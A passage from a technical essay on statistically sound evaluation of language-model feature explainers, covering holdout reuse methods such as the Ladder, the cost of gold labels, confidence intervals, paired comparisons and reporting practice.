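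Rogers and colleagues also propose a method called Guess and Check. A mechanism such as Thresholdout guesses an answer and a margin of error, and the method then checks both against a separate holdout set and corrects them if necessary. The margins are valid whatever the analyst does. At about 2,000 data points, the method began to outperform simply using fresh data for every question. A team with 1,000 features is therefore better off dividing them. Three portions of 333 allow three rounds of testing without added noise, with every score within 10 points of the truth at 95% confidence.

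### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted a leaderboard that stays accurate when contestants submit again and again. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps track of the best score it has reported. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of 3 points, six submissions might go like this:

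| Submission | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual test score | 50.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Reported best | 51% | 51% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 57% |

Under the Ladder, the team never finds out that submission 5 scored slightly higher than submission 3. Someone who combines many lucky guesses needs to know about these small differences.

The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for small test sets. For 20 submissions on 1,000 features, Blum and Hardt's theorem limits the error of the reported best score to about 30 points with the most favourable step size, which is worse than the 26-point limit for 20 rounds of full scores. But the Ladder's limit grows very slowly, reaching about 36 points after 1,000 submissions, by which time full scores have no useful limit.

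Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder replaces the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This margin is 1 percentage point if two explainers get the same verdict on 90% of 1,000 features, and 1.4 points if they get the same verdict on 80%. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the practical Ladder was no more misleading than the best score from the same number of random submissions. It also did little harm to honest contestants, changing only a few places in the top ten when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

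A margin of 1 point is acceptable on 1,000 features because a team could hardly tell such a small difference from luck. This makes the Ladder a good rule for accepting changes on a validation set, but it doesn't justify using the final test set early, since Blum and Hardt describe the significance test behind the margin as a heuristic. The whole team also has to share one Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so five developers with separate accounts would need about five times as many features as one developer.

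### Only pass or fail

The Generic Holdout of Nakkiran and Błasiok reveals even less. The team sets a pass mark in advance, and the person who holds the test set answers only "pass" or "fail". The team may keep submitting new explainers until one passes, and then it has to stop.

If a team learns only whether each attempt passed or failed, it can make repeated attempts with a slightly higher pass mark. As long as every answer is "fail", the team builds the same explainers it would have built if someone had said "fail" each time without looking at the test set. Twenty attempts therefore count as 20 explainers fixed in advance. Suppose a team wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its explainer's true score is above 50%. On 1,000 features, the pass mark has to be 53.9% for a single attempt and 55.5% for up to 20, which is 1.6 points higher. To have a 90% chance of reaching 55.5% on a given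 attempt, an explainer needs a true score of about 57.5%.

The team doesn't learn how close it came to passing, so it still needs a validation set to guide its work. The passing explainer's score on the set used for the pass-or-fail check will also be a little too high on average, because the team stopped when it passed. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout set for the published figure, which would have a standard error of about 2.2 points if that set had 500 features. They also suggest that journals could hold the data and give the pass-or-fail answers.

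### What fresh gold labels cost

A new test set avoids all these complications, but good labels are much scarcer than features. At the 11.5% yield of Meng and colleagues' manual check, a team would have to inspect about 8,700 features to get 1,000 gold labels. The check covered only 200 features, so the real number could be from 6,000 to 13,000.

If a person spends two minutes on each feature, 8,700 features take 290 hours. If a language model does most of the filtering, a person needs about 33 hours to check the 1,000 labels it keeps. A dictionary of 262,000 features could supply 30 such test sets. The team could also write new labels for features that have a clear pattern but a wrong label, which were almost as common in the manual check as features with correct labels. The team would then need to inspect only about 4,400 features, and the test would cover features that a filter normally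 discards.

How this compares with reusing a test set depends on what the team wants to learn from each test. The table shows what ten successive explainers would require if their test scores must stay within 5.5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Ten is realistic, since two real projects that Hubis and colleagues examined went through eight versions each.

| Method | Gold labels | Features to inspect |
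|---|---|---|
| A fresh test set for each explainer | 10,000 | 87,000 |
| One test set, full score each time | 15,000 | 131,000 |
| One test set, each answer one of five ranges | 3,300 | 29,000 |
| One test set, pass or fail until the first pass | 1,000 | 8,700 |

Reusing one test set saves labels only if the team accepts less informative answers than full scores. With full scores, reuse takes more labels than drawing a fresh set every time. The five ranges come from a system by Hubis and colleagues that reports roughly how far apart the validation and test scores are, so that developers know when to replace the validation set. For a much stricter standard, with errors of at most 1 point at 99% confidence, they calculated that ten rounds would take 108,000 labels instead of 380,000.

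These figures hold even for a team that exploits every score as effectively as possible. The history of ImageNet suggests that an ordinary team does much less damage, so the second row is probably far too pessimistic for most projects. But a team with only 1,000 test features can't show that its own reuse was harmless unless it has fresh labels to compare with. Fresh labels are worth collecting for two or three major versions of an explainer.

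The cheapest way to get several test sets is to label 3,000 features at once and divide them at random into three sealed sets, which will be equally difficult on average. If the team labels a new set a year later with a different filter, the scores may shift for reasons unrelated to the explainer, as they did with the new ImageNet images.

### When may a team run the test again?

If a run crashes and nobody has looked at partial results, the team can run the same frozen explainer again, but it should record the crash. If the explainer itself caused the crash, for example by returning an empty description, the team should either count that description as wrong or reproduce the fault on validation features and fix it there. Otherwise the team would be repairing the explainer for the test features on which it failed.

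A scoring bug is different because it would make the published number wrong. Suppose the code shifted the list of labels by one, so the judge compared each description with the label of the next feature. The team has to fix the bug and rescore every system, including the baselines. If the person who found the bug hadn't seen the scores, the correction can't have depended on them.

Bugs found after a low score need more care, even if they are real. Suppose one bug lowers the score by 2 points and another raises it by 2, so they cancel out. A disappointed team searches the code, fixes the bug that lowered its score and stops looking, which leaves the score 2 points too high. A team happy with its score would probably not have searched at all. The best protection is to test the scoring program before the final run. If the team submits the reference labels as descriptions, the score should be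 close to 100%, and if it shuffles them among the features, the score should be very low. Both checks work on validation features.

After a low test score, the team can record the result, go back to the validation set and save the next explainer for a new test set. A low score doesn't justify rerunning the test, because a new random seed or a different judge gives the team a second chance at a lucky result. If the team wants to average several runs because the judge is inconsistent, it has to choose the number of runs beforehand.

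The old test set becomes a validation set as soon as someone uses its results to decide what to change. The team can then read every failure and label in it without further loss, and those 1,000 gold labels are probably the best development data the team has. The team should record the date of the change and tell everyone who works on the explainer, because any later score on the same features is a validation score.

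## What should a report of an explainer's performance contain?

A reader who learns only that an explainer scored 56.1% can't tell which features the figure covers, how much of it could be luck, or whether the test set guided any choices. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a general 32-item checklist for reporting this kind of information, written for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Most papers on explainers fall outside that scope because they propose a new method, but Kapoor and colleagues say parts of the checklist can help with such papers too.

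An attempt to reproduce the results of 255 machine learning papers from the text alone failed for 93 of them. Checklists seem to help. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, came with the necessary code and data. After the organisers introduced a checklist the next year, more than 75% did.

### What two papers disclose

Applied to explainers, the most relevant items give the following comparison:

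| What a reader needs to know | Meng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the team sampled and filtered test features | Full filtering rules, but no pass rate | 50 per layer; no filter described |
| How it separated training and test features | No feature in both sets within a dictionary | Whole features held out; a lookup baseline gives a sense of the overlap |
| What it used each set for | Low-Index Gold for the maps' checkpoints; no account of how it chose the default settings | No validation set described |
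| How many systems it tried | 26 trained explainers built on the largest model (21 of them for layer 16), all with scores | Final systems with scores; some early experiments without |
| Which judge and prompts it used | Dated model version, settings and full prompts | Model name and full prompt |
| How uncertain the scores are | One run per configuration, as the paper states; no intervals | Standard errors and paired tests; no repeated training runs described |

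The missing pass rate matters because the score covers only features that passed the filter. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar case in social media research, where the accuracy of predictions about a post's reach depends heavily on how popular a post must be to enter the dataset. Reporting how many features remain after each filtering stage would take one line.

A report should also give the exact version of the judge. Kapoor and colleagues warn that proprietary models can change without adequate notice. Meng and colleagues used an open model with a date in its name, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, so anyone can run the same judge years from now. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, which only OpenAI can keep available.

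A report should list every use of the test set, as the default settings of Meng and colleagues' large explainer show. The team trained 16 versions of it on all 48,000 labels. One has the default settings, and the others differ in the prompt or in where, how or how strongly they insert the feature's vector. The default came first of the 16 on Global Gold, but 11th on Global Train-Standard. If we leave out the version with the weakest injection and assume that the other 15 are equally good, the default had a 1 in 15 chance of coming first on Global Gold. It may have been lucky, but we would also expect this pattern if the team had picked the default by its Global Gold score. A sentence on how they chose it would settle the question. Either way, the effect on the score is small, because the other 14 comparable versions averaged 54.3%, less than 2 points below the default.

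### How precise is a single score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the number of test items and the standard error with every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the 56.1% on 1,000 Global Gold features, this gives

$$0.561\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.561\times0.439}{1000}}=0.561\pm0.031,$$

or 53.0% to 59.2%. The 80.5% on 200 Low-Index Gold features has a wider interval of ±5.5 points, from 75.0% to 86.0%. If a team drew many test sets in the same way and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the explainer's true score. The interval allows only for luck in drawing the features. It doesn't allow for the judge's errors, leaked labels or selection.

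For scores with partial credit, the standard error is calculated from the actual spread of the scores. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 0.9 for their score of 76.0, so the interval is about ±1.8 points. The yes-or-no formula would have given a standard error of 1.1. Miller noticed that the technical report on the Llama 3 models used the yes-or-no formula for scores with partial credit, which made some intervals too wide.

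A more serious mistake is to treat related features as independent. An explainer that correctly describes one feature for plural nouns will probably get the next one right too, so the second tells us less than a feature for something new. If the features come in groups of $m$, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of $r$, the effective number of independent features is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

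With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 2.2, so 1,000 features carry about as much information as 455 independent ones. The interval around 56.1% widens from ±3.1 to ±4.6 points.

Correlation between test questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34, about three times as much, after adjusting for shared passages. On another reading test, the adjustment added only about 10%, so a team has to measure the correlation in its own data.

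A random sample of 1,550 features out of about four million should contain few that closely resemble each other, though many may still share a common label. The adjustment matters more if a team moves whole groups of similar features into the test set to test its explainer on unfamiliar kinds of features.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would widen a margin of ±3.1 points to between about ±5 and ±8. The finding doesn't come from tests of explainers, so it is only a reason to check whether the reported margin is too small.

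### Comparing two explainers feature by feature

Suppose explainer A scores 56.0% and explainer B scores 52.5% on the same 1,000 features. If we treat the scores as if they came from separate samples, the difference is 3.5 ± 4.4 points, and B could easily be as good as A. But both explainers faced the same easy and hard features, and the totals don't show how often their verdicts differed. These two invented cases have the same totals:

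| | Both match the label | Only A matches | Only B matches | Neither matches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar explainers | 500 | 60 | 25 | 415 | 3.5 ± 1.8 points |
| Explainers with unrelated verdicts | 294 | 266 | 231 | 209 | 3.5 ± 4.4 points |

McNemar's test uses only the features on which the verdicts differ, and the first case has 85 of these. If the explainers were equally good, each of the 85 would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 25 would happen about once in 5,000 tests. In the second case, a split at least as uneven as 266 to 231 would happen about 13% of the time, so this split is weak evidence that A is better. A paper should therefore print all four counts, or at least the two for features where only one explainer matches.

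McNemar's test needs yes-or-no verdicts. For partial credit or simulation scores, a team can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 features at random from the 1,000 in the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the difference between the two explainers' average scores on the drawn features.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

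Both explainers' scores for a feature are drawn together, which preserves the pairing. If the features are related, the team should draw whole groups of related features instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise draws paraphrases of a question as a group. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides routines for paired and clustered comparisons.

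Li and colleagues compared simulation scores using paired t-tests, which gave results that readers couldn't have inferred from the individual standard errors of 0.7 or 0.8. The best explainer scored 45.6. They report that a score of 45.1 was significantly lower, but that a score of 44.6 was not. The explainers that scored 45.6 and 45.1 are two fine-tuned versions of the same model, so they probably do well on the same features, which makes even a half-point difference between them easier to detect. The explainer that scored 44.6 started from a different Llama model.

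Papers often report only total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 comparisons of language models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For explainers that score around 56% on 1,000 features, this is 1.6 points, so a difference of less than about 3 points would be inconclusive. For closely related explainers, like those in the first row of the table, the standard error of the difference can be smaller than the rule predicts.

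The more explainers a report compares, the more likely it is that at least one difference will look significant by luck. Six explainers form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims about their ranking held up only in an analysis that both paired the models' results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons. A team can avoid most of the correction by naming its main comparison before the test.

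### Would another training run give the same score?

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so a second run with the same settings but a different random seed produces a slightly different explainer. This variation between runs is separate from sampling error, and measuring one doesn't account for the other.

For example, five training runs might score 55.8%, 56.0%, 56.1%, 56.3% and 56.3% on the same 1,000 features. The small spread shows that training is stable, but it would be wrong to report the result as 56.1% ± 0.2. Another random sample of 1,000 features could easily raise or lower all five scores together by 2 points. For this reason, Wang criticises evaluations that report only the spread between runs.

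Li and colleagues' standard errors and paired tests are good evidence about the particular explainers they trained, but they can't show how much a new run would change the scores. Meng and colleagues state that they ran each configuration once and didn't measure variation between random seeds. Disclosing this doesn't make their scores more precise, but it helps readers avoid making too much of small differences.

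Their results do allow a rough estimate of the variation between runs. The 15 versions with adequate injection have very similar designs, and their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on both Global Gold and Global Train-Standard. If the designs are equally good, this scatter comes from training and from small differences in how the versions handle individual features. The true variation could be larger, because the team used the same random seed every time.

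Variation between training runs hardly matters for a single score. Adding its standard deviation of 0.9 points to the sampling error widens the interval around 56.1% from ±3.1 to about ±3.5. It matters more for comparisons, because pairing reduces the sampling error but not the variation between training runs. Two equally good versions, each trained once, could differ by up to about 2.4 points. When Meng and colleagues doubled the training labels from 12,000 to 24,000, agreement on Global Gold rose from 49.2% to 50.6%, which could be due to chance. The next doubling raised it to 56.1%, which is probably a real gain, because even the 54.3% average of the similar versions is 3.7 points above the result for 24,000 labels.

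Three runs of the largest explainer would take about six hours on four GPUs. The team should report all three scores and their average, because reporting only the best run would again select for luck.

### Baselines, breakdowns and failed experiments

Every baseline should be tested on the same features and scored by the same judge as the explainer. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how much tuning the baselines received, since a new method can look good just because the baselines were tuned less. Meng and colleagues compare their explainer with the same model before training. This comparison shows that training works, but the untrained model is very easy to beat. A lookup baseline would be a harder test.

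The choice of baseline can also decide a close result. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the large model's explainer with the linear map scored 0.6 points higher on Global Train-Standard than an explainer trained on 24,000 of the small model's own labels. Meng and colleagues also trained a version on only 12,000 labels, and it scored 19.6%, 1.4 points higher than the large model's explainer with the map. It would be wrong to switch baselines just because one got a better test score, and more training data is a sensible reason to prefer the 24,000-label version. But the gain is not good evidence for the map, because it becomes a loss against the 12,000-label version.

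A single headline score can hide large differences between layers. With 12,000 training labels for each layer of the largest Gemma model, agreement on Global Gold fell steadily with depth:

| Layer | 16 | 31 | 40 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 49.2% | 39.6% | 37.1% | 20.2% |

The 56.1% is for layer 16, so someone who wants to explain features at layer 53 should ignore it. As Meng and colleagues point out, the decline at deeper layers doesn't show that those layers are inherently harder, because each layer has its own dictionary and test features.

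Li and colleagues report one average over 31 layers. With 50 test features per layer, a single layer's score would be accurate to about ±10 points, which is enough to spot a layer where the explainer fails badly but not to rank the layers. Averages for the early, middle and late layers would be accurate to about ±3 points.

Scores for each type of feature would be just as useful. Meng and colleagues sort their hand-picked examples into features for a recurring word, for a local structure such as a prefix, and for a more abstract meaning, but they don't give a score for each type. Separate scores for rare and common features would also help. A team should choose these categories before the test, because otherwise it can keep dividing the features until its explainer looks good on some group.

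A report should also include failed experiments. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that they tried to explain features from other components of the model, and that the explainers struggled. This helps anyone planning the same experiment, and it would help more if the footnote included the scores and the number of attempts.

If a report claims that a change made no difference, it should state the smallest difference the test was likely to detect. If two explainers' verdicts differ on 8.5% of features, as in the first row of the paired example, a test on 1,000 features has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.6 points. With 200 features, the difference would have to be 5.8 points to have the same chance of being detected. Miller works through a case with somewhat noisier scores and finds that detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 970 items.

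### One published result, rewritten

Meng and colleagues write that, for the 1-billion-parameter model, using the map "improves performance over the native verbalizer on all three test sets". The native verbalizer is the explainer trained on the small model's own labels. The sentence is correct, and an appendix states openly that Low-Index Gold decided which checkpoint to keep. But a reader of the main text would probably take the gain of 3.5 points on that set as the best evidence for the map. The same results could appear like this:

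> On 1,000 Global Gold features from the 1-billion-parameter model, the large model's explainer with the map scored 17.4% and the small model's own explainer scored 14.7%, a difference of 2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to 5.9, without pairing). On 1,000 Global Train-Standard features, the difference was 0.6 points (−2.8 to 4.0). Neither set influenced the choice of checkpoint. The team chose one of five checkpoints by its score on 200 Low-Index Gold features, so the scores on that set (39.0% and 35.5%) are validation results. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the map scored 7.3 points lower than the model's own explainer on Global Gold (−11.5 to −3.1). The team trained each system once and used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 as the judge.
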